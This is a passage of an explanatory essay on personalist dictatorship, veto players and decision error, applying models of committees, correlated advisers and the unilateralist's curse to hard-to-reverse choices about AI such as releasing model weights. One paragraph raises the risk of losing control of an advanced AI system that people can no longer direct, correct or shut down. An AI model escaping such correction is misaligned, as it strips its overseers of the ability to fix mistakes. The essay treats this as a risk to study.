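# Personalist leadership and top-down error in high-stakes technology decisions

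## What personalist rule is and how it is measured

Personalist rule is government in which one leader controls policy, appointments and the security forces, with little constraint from party, army, courts or legislature. Saddam Hussein's Iraq is a standard example. In an institutionalised autocracy, the opposite type of non-democracy, a party, an army or a ruling body can in practice refuse the leader or replace him. Mexico was one under the Institutional Revolutionary Party, which held power for seven decades and changed its president every six years.

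The difference matters a good deal when the decision concerns a dangerous technology. Every leader believes some false things. In most governments, a leader can't change policy on the basis of a false belief without the agreement of other people or bodies, known as veto players. Where there are none, the leader's mistake goes straight into plans, budgets and orders. This is a top-down error, a mistake in the leader's own judgement that the rest of the system carries out. It lasts until a correction mechanism, such as a vote, a court ruling or a colleague with the standing to object, stops or reverses it. The best-known cases are Mao Zedong's farming campaigns of the late 1950s and Joseph Stalin's support for the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. The absence of veto players also lets a leader give up a dangerous project on his own authority, as Muammar Gaddafi did with Libya's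 nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The same issue now arises with artificial intelligence, both in China, where many scholars compare Xi Jinping's authority with Mao's, and in democracies and companies where a president or a founder can decide a great deal alone.

### Personal rule and harsh rule

Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu (2025), in *The Personalist Penalty*, define personalist rule as the concentration of power and decisions in a small group, often arranged around one person. Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, whose book *How Dictatorships Work* (2018) supplies much of the field's data, define personalism more narrowly, as the extent to which a dictator has "personal discretion and control over the key levers of power", free of any veto from the military high command or the party's executive committee. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda adopt this definition in *Personalism in Dictatorships*.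 The narrower definition is better for studying top-down error, because the members of a small group can still argue with one another.

Neither definition requires a regime to be cruel. The Soviet Union after Stalin and China after Mao were severe autocracies, with no legal opposition and no free press, yet Blattman and colleagues class both as relatively institutionalised. The Soviet party's Central Committee removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Turkey under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, especially after the failed coup of 2016, and Venezuela under Hugo Chávez kept contested elections while power collected in one office. In *The latent characteristics that structure autocratic rule*, Wright extracted three separate dimensions from dozens of features of dictatorships: party dominance, military rule and personalism. These were statistically unrelated to the usual scales from democracy to autocracy.

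Personalism and repression are separate concepts, and specialists disagree about whether they tend to occur together. Frantz, Andrea Kendall-Taylor and Wright report in Good Authority's 2018 article *Did Xi Jinping just become China's strongman* that repression rises as a leader personalises power, even after accounting for foreign conflict and domestic dissent. Blattman and colleagues hold that personalist dictatorships are not necessarily more repressive than institutionalised ones. Repression has its own effect on error. Frightened subordinates censor themselves, so the ruler loses information he needs. Blattman and colleagues suggest that the damage is worse when he then decides alone.

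A party rulebook cannot settle whether a leader faces a real veto. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda point out that formal institutions limit him only if they bind him, which in a dictatorship comes down to whether insiders could credibly throw him out. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, adds that insiders need more than offices. They must also be able to act together, and Kaire puts the relation in a short formula:

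collective action = S + (C × S)

Here S is how much power the leader shares and C is the cohesion of the elite, which is high when the regime contains few distinct interests. If S is close to zero, so is the whole expression, however united the elite may be. Kaire gives the example of North Korea, where the Workers' Party has hardly any organised rival, but the leader shares so little power that nobody in the party can challenge him. If S is large and C is small, insiders hold real power but cannot act together to use it. Bringing new groups into a regime can therefore strengthen its leader. Kaire quotes the former Mexican president Miguel de la Madrid, who recalled that his own power grew once the regime let in new political forces, because the old guard saw that he had other options.

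### What the measures count

Researchers cannot observe a leader's freedom of action directly, so they infer it from what they can observe. Different studies use rather different indicators.

In 1999 Geddes proposed what is now the oldest scheme in wide use, and she, Wright and Frantz extended it in 2014. It sorts regimes into personalist, military, dominant-party and monarchic categories, with hybrids, according to who ultimately holds power. Each regime keeps its label for as long as it lasts. The political scientist Milan Svolik objected that the categories overlap, and that a fixed label makes it very hard to say when a party dictatorship became a personal one. For the People's Republic of China, for example, a single label covers Mao, the more collective leadership that followed him, and Xi.

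Geddes, Wright and Frantz answered this in 2018 with an index that can change every year. For each dictatorship and each year, they ask eight questions:

1. Does access to office depend on personal loyalty to the leader?
2. Did the leader create a new support party after taking power?
3. Does he control appointments to the party's executive committee?
4. Is that committee missing, or a rubber stamp for his decisions?
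5. Does he personally control the security apparatus?
6. Does he promote officers loyal to himself or from his own group, or force others to retire?
7. Has he created a paramilitary unit, presidential guard or new security force loyal to himself?
8. Does he imprison or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial?

They do not simply add up the answers. They use an item response model, a technique from educational testing, where examiners infer a pupil's ability from questions of unequal difficulty. Let θ stand for a regime's true but unobservable degree of personalism. The model takes the probability of a "yes" to question k to be

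P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α_k θ − β_k)))

β_k sets how personalised a regime must be before a "yes" becomes likely, and α_k sets how sharply the question separates more personalised regimes from less personalised ones. For example, if α = 2 and β = 1, the chance of a "yes" is 27 percent for a regime at θ = 0 and 73 percent at θ = 1. The estimation finds the values of θ, α and β that best fit all the answers at once, and the published index runs from 0 to 1. Because the index varies from year to year, Escribà-Folch and Timoneda could use it to trace how leaders accumulate power. Personalism rises quickly in a leader's early years and levels off after about twenty years, and new dictators tend to personalise the army further than the party.

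Kaire criticizes models of this type for using the same α and β in every country, so that a single ruling party counts as much where there is a working legislature or a dominant army as where there is neither. Kaire's measure, which covers 204 autocracies from 1946 to 2017, lets the weights vary between countries.

Jennifer Gandhi and Jane Sumner's index of power consolidation (2020) applies a similar model to different evidence: how many posts the ruler holds, whether his relatives hold office, whether a party exists and who founded it, and how independent he is of the military. It gives less weight to control of the military and security services than Geddes, Wright and Frantz's index does. It also smooths the scores within each leader's tenure, which probably makes a sudden seizure of power look more gradual than it was.

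Two other measures come from datasets that also cover democracies. Polity, a long-running project that scores countries' political institutions, rates "executive constraints" on a scale from 1 to 7. These are regular limits that "accountability groups" place on the chief executive; in a dictatorship, such a group might be a ruling party or a council of generals. Personalist dictatorships typically score 1. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda think this is a poor guide to personalism because it captures only institutional limits and hardly varies among dictatorships. Witold Henisz's index of veto players (2000) counts the branches of government that can block a policy change and adjusts for how far their preferences agree, since a legislature that wants whatever the president wants is a weak obstacle. About 75 percent of the observations for autocracies score zero. Because the index counts branches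 of government, a politburo that could overrule its leader would barely affect the score.

### How badly they agree

Blattman and colleagues compared these five measures with a sixth, an index of "presidentialism" that the V-Dem project builds from experts' ratings of legal checks on the executive. They turned each measure into a yes-or-no indicator and calculated the correlations between them across autocracies, mostly for 1960 to 2010. The correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.46, and most were around 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Eight rival measures of whether a country is an autocracy correlate at between 0.73 and 0.92, so political scientists agree much more on whether a country is an autocracy than on whether one person runs it.

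The highest correlation, 0.46, is between Polity's constraints and Henisz's veto players, both of which score formal institutions. The next highest, 0.43, is between the two measures that Geddes, Wright and Frantz built. Gandhi and Sumner's index and the eight-question index were both designed to detect personal power in dictatorships, but they correlate at 0.125. Some of this disagreement may come from dividing each scale in two, because a regime just above the line on one scale and just below it on another counts as a complete disagreement, and most of the scales have no natural cut-off. But cut-offs seem unlikely to explain all of a gap that wide.

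All six measures classify Augusto Pinochet's Chile as personalist, though the dates vary. They differ on Iran, under both the Shah and the ayatollahs, and on Mao, whom most people would name first as a personalist ruler. Soviet Russia has no score in Polity or Henisz. China and the Soviet Union had the most famous top-down errors in agriculture, yet they are among the countries for which these measures are least useful. The case for calling Mao or Stalin personalist therefore rests on what historians know about how each man made decisions.

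The measures are still useful. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite case comparisons in which the eight-question index and Wright's later version of it tracked the steady rise of individual dictators better than the alternatives. But general claims about personalist regimes, including counts of them, are only as reliable as the measure behind them. Even the finding that such regimes grow more slowly appears with some measures but not others. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, put personalist dictatorships at 23 percent of all autocracies in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010, when its data end.

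### The Chinese party bodies, and where Xi falls

In China the Communist Party outranks the government at every level, and four party bodies matter most. The largest is the Central Committee, which has 205 full members and meets at least once a year in a session called a plenum. The Politburo is drawn from the Central Committee and had 23 members in March 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China Primer* (2026). Seven Politburo members form the Politburo Standing Committee, the country's top decision-making body, and each runs a major part of the political system. The Central Military Commission commands the armed forces, which formally serve the party and not the state. Xi leads the party as General Secretary and has chaired the commission since 2012.

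The Central Committee formally supervises the Politburo. Xinhua's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) reports that at the October 2026 plenum, 162 full members and 117 alternates heard Xi present the Politburo's report on its own work and unanimously endorsed that work. They also adopted a resolution on party discipline after Xi explained the draft.

The Central Military Commission began its current term in 2022 with seven members. Asia Society's *IBB Elite Politics* (2026) lists the five it has since lost: Li Shangfu in October 2023, Miao Hua in November 2024, He Weidong in October 2025, and both Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff, in January 2026. Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026) announced that the party had expelled the last two in September, after the Politburo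 approved the commission's reports on them. By then the commission consisted of Xi and one general, Zhang Shengmin. The October plenum promoted Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo, which until then had no serving officer left, according to NPR's *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026). The party followed its formal procedures throughout. An index of personalism tries to measure whether anyone could have blocked these decisions, and purges are ambiguous evidence of that, because a leader may purge rivals who are too weak to resist or rivals he fears have grown too strong.

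Gandhi and Sumner's scores end in 2008 and those of Geddes, Wright and Frantz in 2010, both before Xi took power. Frantz, Kendall-Taylor and Wright informally answered the eight questions for him in 2018, just after China abolished presidential term limits. They found that access to high office depended on loyalty to Xi and that he largely controlled appointments to the party's executive committee and the security apparatus. But he had no security force loyal to him alone, and he had risen through an established party, which tends to resist capture better than a party its leader has founded. They concluded that he was moving towards personalist dictatorship but had not yet established one. Wen, in *The Personalist Republic of China*, argues that he now has, citing a Standing Committee made up of loyalists, a premier reduced to an administrative assistant and soldiers who pledge allegiance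 to the chairman personally. The essay is a commentary and gives no score, but a military commission of only two members is hard to reconcile with the more cautious 2018 conclusion.

### AI decisions that are hard to take back

Governments and companies can revise most of their decisions about AI within months, but a few are harder to undo. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies. Training a very capable model is also hard to undo, because thieves can steal it and rivals learn from its existence that such a model can be built. Armed forces that plan around AI for targeting or early warning may be unable to withdraw it once an adversary has done the same. Stopping can be hard to reverse too. A country that halts its research for some years may fall behind and lose the people it needs to start again, which is a serious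 problem if the halt was a mistake.

The stakes are highest with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Many researchers worry that such a system, or a less general one with enough autonomy, could lead to loss of control, where people can no longer direct, correct or shut it down. Political mechanisms for correcting mistakes all depend on someone noticing the mistake, having the authority to act, and still having the means to do so. After a loss of control, people would no longer have those means. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is, and past experience gives a leader little help in deciding which of them to believe. By contrast, a bad enough harvest eventually shows that a theory of farming was wrong, and farmers can plant again the next season.

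## How the number of deciders changes the odds of a serious mistake

The chance of an initial mistake matters much more when a government can't reverse its decision, and that chance depends partly on how many people have to agree. The standard treatment is Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz's *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). It covers firms and economies that choose among projects, but the reasoning also applies to a government deciding whether to build a weapon or release an AI model.

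### One judge or two

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, judges turn down some good projects and approve some bad ones. Suppose each of two judges approves a good project with probability 0.8 and a bad one with probability 0.3. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, the second judge reviews whatever the first has approved, and the project goes ahead only if both approve. In a polyarchy, either judge can start a project without the other.

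If the two judges err independently, a good project passes the hierarchy with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and a bad one with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. A polyarchy stops a project only when both judges reject it, so good projects pass with probability 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 and bad ones with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51.

Suppose good and bad projects are equally likely, a good one gains 1, and a bad one loses L. The table gives the average value of a proposal under each arrangement and, for comparison, under a committee of three that votes by majority.

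| Arrangement | Approves good | Approves bad | Value if L = 0.5 | Value if L = 1 | Value if L = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.25 | −0.35 |
| Two, both must approve | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.10 |
| Two, either may approve | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.35 | 0.23 | −0.80 |
| Three, majority decides | 0.90 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | −0.09 |

Requiring two judges to approve a project works better than relying on one when a bad project causes a loss of more than about 0.76. Below that figure, it is better to let either judge approve. A single judge never does better than both two-person arrangements, whatever numbers the example uses. If one judge approves a project with probability p, a hierarchy (both must approve) approves it with probability p² and a polyarchy (either can approve) with probability 2p − p². These average to p, so the single judge always falls midway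 between the two arrangements. A majority of three judges approves fewer bad projects and rejects fewer good ones than a single judge.

Sah and Stiglitz extended the analysis in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) to committees of n members that approve a project when at least k vote for it. The best k rises as bad projects become more common or more harmful. Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems* (1991) explains the rule by how much each vote changes the odds that the project is good. With the judges used here, each vote in favour multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.3, and each vote against multiplies them by 0.2/0.7. In a committee of seven, the odds are about 1.2 to 1 with four votes in favour, 11 to 1 with five and 103 to 1 with six. The committee should go ahead only if the odds exceed L, so a project that could do a hundred times more harm than good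 needs at least six of the seven votes.

Requiring more approvals also raises the chance of rejecting a good idea. Sah suggests that people are especially likely to reject good ideas that are unfamiliar, and gives the example of photocopying, where nearly all the big office-equipment companies except Xerox saw no attractive market. If one company had been deciding for the whole industry, the technology might well have been delayed. A second veto also adds less protection than the simple multiplication implies, because a judge who knows that nobody will check his approval typically sets a higher bar than one whose approval a colleague will review.

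Vetoes also protect projects already under way, even if they are dangerous. If the proposal is to shut down a weapons programme, requiring two approvals cuts the chance of a justified shutdown from 0.80 to 0.64. This is the best argument for a leader who can stop things on his own authority, as Gaddafi did. But if either of two people can order the halt, the chance rises to 0.96, though unjustified halts also become more likely. If a project's main danger lies in going ahead, it makes sense to require several people's approval to start it but only one person's to stop it.

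### What a single decider can offer

If adding judges of equal ability can always improve on one judge, the case for a single decider must rest on speed, unity of action or superior judgement.

Speed is an advantage when the stakes are modest. In the hierarchy above, the second judge sees only the 55 percent of proposals that the first approved, so each proposal takes 1.55 reviews on average. When L = 1, the extra approval adds 0.025 to the value of a proposal, and a single judge is better overall if each review costs more than about 0.045. When L = 5, a single judge loses on average even if reviews are free, so refusing every proposal would be better. Delay also does harm, and Sah notes that the harm is probably greater when conditions change quickly. A country under attack can't wait for a committee, but few decisions about developing a technology are that urgent.

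Lenin argued for unity, hoping that society would become "a single office and a single factory". Soviet planners expected the gains from coordinating agriculture under a single authority to more than make up for weaker incentives. Sah replies that coordination depends on communication, which is never perfect, and that past some point more coordination does harm. The official at the centre also has to wait for reports from everyone else.

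The most serious of these arguments is that a single decider may have superior judgement. A judge who approved 90 percent of good projects and only 10 percent of bad ones would beat two ordinary judges in a hierarchy until a bad project lost 26 times what a good one gained. Sah doubts that a political system can find such a person and verify their judgement. China's imperial bureaucracy, which lasted more than two thousand years, relied on choosing a small governing elite by merit, but candidates learn to prepare for any well-known test, and nobody can fully foresee which abilities a country will need later. A centralised system may end up with a leader like Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore or one like Idi Amin of Uganda.

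There is also a statistical reason to doubt that picking the best person to decide is the best policy. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, Budescu and colleagues, 2014) compared a group's weighted average estimate with the estimate of one member, including cases where the choice of member favours the more skilled. It measured accuracy by squared error, which counts large mistakes heavily. The weighted average almost always did better than trying to pick the best member, even when the members were biased, because averaging cancels part of each person's random error. The exception is when the group can identify its best member with certainty. This is sometimes possible with puzzles whose solution is obvious once found, but rarely with forecasts about a new technology. A government that has someone with exceptional judgment can put that person on the committee and give their view extra weight.

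### When advisers share the leader's mistakes

Everything so far assumes that judges make their mistakes independently, but people who read the same reports and owe their careers to the same leader probably don't.

Let each of n members estimate the danger of some project, with an error of variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between any two members' errors. The sum of the errors has variance nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ², where the first part comes from the members individually and the second from every pairing of one with another. Dividing by n² gives the variance of the committee's average error:

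σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The second term shrinks as the committee grows, but the first does not, so the variance cannot fall below ρσ². Clemen and Winkler (1985) describe the same effect in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, where a set of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones. If every pair of sources has the same correlation ρ, that number is n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), which never exceeds 1/ρ.

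The Politburo Standing Committee currently has seven members. If ρ is 0.8, the average error of a committee that size has 83 percent of the variance of one person's error, and the seven members are worth about 1.2 independent ones. If ρ is 0.2, it has 31 percent of the variance, and they are worth 3.2. The difference is greater for serious mistakes, defined here as errors of more than 2σ in the dangerous direction. If errors follow a normal distribution, one person makes such a mistake about 2.3 percent of the time, a committee with ρ = 0.8 about 1.4 percent of the time, and a committee with ρ = 0.2 about 0.02 percent. The last figure is likely too low, because real errors are probably more extreme than a normal distribution allows, and averaging does not remove a bias that every member shares. Still, a committee whose members think differently is far safer than the leader alone, while a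 committee of loyalists is only a little safer. If Wen is right that loyalists now fill the Standing Committee, its ρ is presumably closer to 0.8 than to 0.2, though outsiders can only guess.

Nobody has a good way to measure the error correlation ρ for a politburo, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured it for AI systems that judge which of two answers is better. Ten judges, built from five small open models with two prompt styles each, had an average error correlation of 0.21, making them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. Three much more accurate models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, had a correlation of 0.56 and were equivalent to 1.4. A leader who checks an adviser's claim against three leading AI systems may therefore get far less evidence than three independent opinions would provide.

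Six strong models were equivalent to 1.9 independent judges, and adding five weak ones raised the figure to 3.8 because the weak models made different mistakes. Majority-vote accuracy rose only from 90.0 to 91.5 percent, while the three best models voting alone reached 93.3 percent, so variety only partly made up for lack of skill. Davis-Stober and colleagues similarly find that a less skilled person can improve a group if their errors tend to go in the opposite direction from everyone else's, much as an investor may hold an asset that does well when the others do badly.

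How a meeting is run can change ρ even if its membership stays the same. Davis-Stober and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who could see one another's estimates gave more similar answers, which could make the group less accurate. A leader who opens the discussion with his own view probably has the same effect on his advisers. Subordinates who report what they think he wants to hear add another error, which affects all the advisers.

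### Why a wider spread of outcomes matters

Someone could accept all this and still see no reason for concern. If a single ruler's errors are as likely to help as to hurt, the country should do as well on average as one with many deciders, though its results would vary more.

Sah offers the analogy of two countries, one that splits its wealth equally among several independent investment managers and one that gives everything to a single manager from the same pool. Expected wealth is the same in both, and only the spread differs, unless a bad enough loss also damages later performance. In Sah's example, a country's credit rating collapses, its projects stop, borrowing stays expensive for years, and a later competent government starts from a much lower base. A centralised country is more likely to suffer such a loss at some point, so its relative performance tends to worsen over time.

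Suppose a government takes twenty decisions, each of which would be ruinous if the government underestimated the danger by more than 2σ. A leader deciding alone has about a 37 percent chance of making at least one ruinous mistake. For a committee of seven, the chance is about 25 percent if ρ = 0.8 and about 0.4 percent if ρ = 0.2. The leader will overestimate the danger as often as he underestimates it, but excessive caution usually means a missed opportunity and cannot make up for a ruinous mistake. Losing control of an advanced AI system would be a ruinous outcome of the most extreme kind.

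Control over appointments spreads the risk further. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, found that the quality of managers varies more over time when fewer people choose them. A ruler who judges talent well fills the government with able people, while one who judges it badly fills it with poor managers, who then make poor appointments themselves. Sah adds that this can lower average output as well as make it less stable. If each additional good manager is worth less than the one before, the gains from having many do not make up for the losses from having few.

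### Why leaders choose loyal advisers

*Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) explains why a dictator may prefer mediocre advisers, even though able ones who disagreed with him would be better for policy. A competent vizier can tell which plotters are likely to succeed, so he knows when he would gain by joining them. Threats of punishment only partly deter him, because a dictator has to survive a plot to punish anyone for it.

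*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2023) models a dictatorship in which the ruler is vulnerable with probability q each period but can't tell when. He appoints a lieutenant of competence θ, between 0 and 1, to warn him. If the ruler is vulnerable, the lieutenant always sees a danger signal. If the ruler is safe, the lieutenant correctly sees that with probability θ and otherwise sees a false danger signal. The ruler follows the lieutenant's advice in choosing between a strong policy, which is costly but keeps him in power, and a weak policy, which costs nothing but brings him down if he is vulnerable. A lieutenant who sees danger and reports it earns a wage w. If he sees danger but says that all is well, he receives a reward R from the new regime if the ruler falls and a punishment π if the ruler survives. Only the lieutenant knows R.

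On seeing the signal, the lieutenant puts the chance that the ruler is really vulnerable at

h = q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − θ))

and it pays him to betray the ruler only if R is greater than (w + (1 − h)π)/h. To see how much competence matters, let q = 0.2, w = 1 and π = 5. A fully competent lieutenant is certain of what he sees, and any reward above 1 will tempt him. At θ = 0.5 the reward has to exceed 13. At θ = 0 the signal means nothing, and he needs more than 25. The least competent lieutenant is the most loyal, for the simple reason that he doesn't know when treachery would work. The ruler pays for this loyalty in bad policy. A lieutenant with θ = 0 sounds the alarm in every period, including the four in five when the ruler is safe, and each time the ruler adopts a costly policy he does not need.

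Repression reduces the number of challenges a dictator faces, but a ruler with a record of repression is more dangerous to leave free, so whoever overthrows him is more likely to repress him in turn. With more to lose, he gives more weight to loyalty and less to competence when choosing advisers. Egorov and Sonin conclude that a dictator who began among brilliant people may end up with poor advisers even if each of his choices was rational. They offer this as an explanation for Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in 2022 and for other disastrous choices by long-serving rulers.

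The theory fits a familiar pattern, but it has limits. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that some dictators have chosen competent people. Nearly two decades after taking power, Francisco Franco brought in technocrats whose reforms of 1957 to 1959 laid the basis for Spain's later boom. Such mistakes also happen without a dictator. Egorov and Sonin mention that the United States decided to invade Iraq in 2003 partly because it badly underestimated what would follow. Competence in their model also means knowledge of threats to the ruler, so a ruler has no reason to fear the skill of a physicist who understands reactors but knows nothing about plots. The model therefore better explains why a dictator's security chiefs and political advisers are weak than why his engineers would be. Technical advice still has to reach him, though, and it may well do so through those same political advisers.

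### When many people can act alone

The arguments so far favour having more deciders, but more deciders can make a serious mistake more likely when each can act without the rest. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which any member can take a step that affects everyone. All the members want the common good, and each acts if he thinks the step would be beneficial. Their judgements contain random errors, so the one who acts tends to be the one who most overrates the step. Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be the one who has overestimated the prize's value.

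In the model, each of N people estimates the value of the step as its true value V plus an independent error. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the probability that at least one person goes ahead with a harmful step is

1 − F(−V)^N

Suppose V is −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. One person deciding alone goes ahead 16 percent of the time. If four people can each act, the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent, and with twenty it is 97 percent. Bostrom and colleagues imagine twenty countries that can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth does it anyway. Their example has the same structure as Sah and Stiglitz's polyarchy, but with many more judges.

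Bostrom and colleagues' real cases include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, thinking a few could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and it took only one. In the late 1970s, when only four governments were thought to know how a hydrogen bomb worked, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* pieced the mechanism together and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than publication. Bostrom and colleagues do not claim to know whether publishing it was a mistake. An AI developer that publishes a model's weights is in much the same position, since other developers' restraint then makes no difference.

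Bostrom and colleagues show that letting only one member of a group decide removes the group's bias towards action, even if the rule for choosing that member is arbitrary, such as picking the tallest. In their example, the chance of a harmful step falls from 58 percent when any of five actors can act alone to 16 percent when one decides. A ruler who controls every laboratory in his country can remove the same bias from decisions about a dangerous line of research, and this is the best theoretical argument for concentrated power over technology.

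A group can also hold the authority. If the five decide by majority vote and abide by the result, the chance that they approve the harmful step falls to about 3 percent, and they would still approve an equally beneficial step 97 percent of the time, against 84 percent for a single decider. In 1974 American biologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss the risks. The moratorium held until their conference at Asilomar the following February, which produced guidelines for resuming the work. Bostrom and colleagues also calculate when people who can't consult one another should act. If the true values of possible steps are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, each of two people should act only when his own estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only when it exceeds 1.

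The curse can also work in reverse when a step needs everyone's agreement, because one member's mistake is enough to block it. For example, each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution, so a beneficial resolution can fail because one of the five misjudges it.

The main objection is that many advances people now value began with individuals who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against the leak. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* presses this objection against Bostrom and colleagues, who had raised it themselves. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were probably so deferential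 that a bias towards acting alone did some good by offsetting that deference. Their reply is fair for technologies where other forces already push developers to act, but weaker where the prevailing pressure is to conform, as it usually is inside a dictatorship.

National authority also stops at the border. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to national law, the same problem arises between countries, because the country with the most favourable view of a risky technology is the most likely to permit it. A personalist ruler removes the unilateralist's curse among his own scientists but becomes a unilateral actor among countries. If five countries are each considering the harmful step in the example and one man decides in each, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 58 percent. If a committee of seven with ρ = 0.2 decides in each country instead, the chance is about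 17 percent.

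## What the data show about the effect of individual leaders

If one person's judgement can determine what a whole country does, a change of leader should change how the country performs. Sah's comparison of one investment manager with several also implies that countries run by one person should differ more widely in their results, for better and for worse. Economists have tested both ideas mostly on economic growth, because nearly every country has growth figures going back decades.

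The simplest test is to compare growth under one leader with growth under the next, but this can mislead, because the economy also affects who leads. Voters tend to re-elect presidents during booms, and coups are less common when growth is high. If a slump brings a new leader to power and then ends, that leader may get credit for a recovery that would have come anyway.

### Leaders who died in office

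Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, got round this problem by studying leaders who died in office from illness or accident. The timing of these deaths has little to do with the state of the economy, so the changes of leader come at nearly random times. Jones and Olken started with 1,108 leaders of 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They excluded the 28 who were assassinated because whatever provokes an assassin may also affect growth. The other 77 included Harold Holt of Australia, who drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka, who fell from a horse. Jones and Olken had enough data to study 57 of the 77.

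For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in income per person over the five years before with the average over the five years after, ignoring the year of the death. The two averages would differ even if leaders had no influence at all. If annual growth has a standard deviation of σ, an average over T years has variance σ²/T, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/T. In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so for five-year averages the variance is 14.4, which means that chance alone typically moves growth by about 3.8 points. The main test statistic, J, measures the actual changes against this benchmark:

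J = average over all deaths of (growth after − growth before)² / (2σ²/T)

If leaders make no difference, J should be about 1. It was 1.31, so growth changed more around these deaths than chance would explain. The extra variance is 0.31 × 14.4, or about 4.5. If the old and new leaders are independent draws from the same pool, each contributes half of that variance, or about 2.25, which gives a standard deviation of 1.5. On that assumption, a leader one standard deviation better than average adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, which after ten years makes a country about 16 percent richer than it would be under an average leader. If successors tend to resemble the people they replace, the true effect is larger.

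The evidence is good but not overwhelming. Chance would produce a J this high about 6 percent of the time. Jones and Olken also ranked each change in growth against all the other changes in the same country's history, and in that test the figure is 1.7 percent. That figure rises to 17 percent if they skip the first two years after the death. However, they found nothing unusual when they moved the whole comparison five or six years earlier, and growth rates did not predict when leaders would die.

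The effect came from autocracies. For the 29 leaders whose countries scored zero or below on Polity's scale from −10 to 10, J was 1.62, which implies that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. For the 22 leaders of more democratic countries, J was 1.00, the value one would expect if leaders made no difference. Constraints seemed to matter within the autocracies as well. Growth changed markedly after the deaths of the nine autocrats who had ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken could detect no effect for the 15 who had ruled with them. Nine leaders is a very small group, and failing to detect an effect does not prove there was none, but this is the pattern one would expect if parties act as veto players.

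The result in democracies has another possible explanation. In an earlier draft, also titled *Do Leaders Matter?*, Jones and Olken (2004) noted that when a democratic leader died, the successor often came from the same party. If the two wanted similar things, growth would stay the same however much power each had. The same can happen in a dictatorship. When Chiang Kai-shek died in 1975 and his son took over in Taiwan, growth continued much as before. The method therefore measures the effect of replacing one leader with the next, which is less than the leader's whole influence.

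### Whether growth improves when an autocrat dies

In their 2004 draft, Jones and Olken made a stronger claim, that growth tends to improve after an autocrat dies, by as much as 3 percentage points a year for the most autocratic rulers. The average improvement for all autocrats was about 1 point and not statistically significant. The larger figures appeared only after they adjusted for how autocratic the ruler was, his age and his time in office. Those figures also depended on giving more weight to countries with steadier growth, and Jones and Olken noted that other weightings made the effect smaller and less certain. The 2005 version omitted the claim.

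In the 2005 version, growth rose by an average of 0.4 points after the deaths of autocrats and fell by 0.5 points after the deaths of democrats, a gap that could easily be chance. Across all 57 deaths, the average change was −0.1 points. Neither the leader's age nor his time in office predicted how growth would change. Jones and Olken also dropped the draft's explanation for the improvement after autocrats' deaths, that small steps towards democracy help growth while large ones hurt it. Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2007), a summary for general readers from Jones's university, likewise reports that the effect of leaders in autocracies was not consistently good or bad.

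The later result fits Sah's argument better than the earlier one did. Replacing one unconstrained ruler with another changes the outcome a good deal, but the direction is unpredictable. In some cases the change was large. Mozambique's economy shrank by 7.7 percent a year under Samora Machel, who nationalised private land and fought a guerrilla insurgency, and grew by 2.4 percent a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. In many other cases, little changed.

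### Whether personalist regimes grow more slowly

Comparing an autocrat with his successor reveals little about whether personal rule harms growth on average, because the successor may rule in much the same way. Blattman and colleagues instead compared whole regimes. In the raw figures for 176 countries from 1961 to 2010, democracies grew an average of 2.4 percent a year, institutionalised autocracies 2.31 percent and personalist autocracies 1.37 percent. A country that grows one percentage point faster each year for fifty years ends up 64 percent richer than it otherwise would.

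Personalist countries may differ from others in many ways besides their government, so Blattman and colleagues also estimated a model of each country's income over time:

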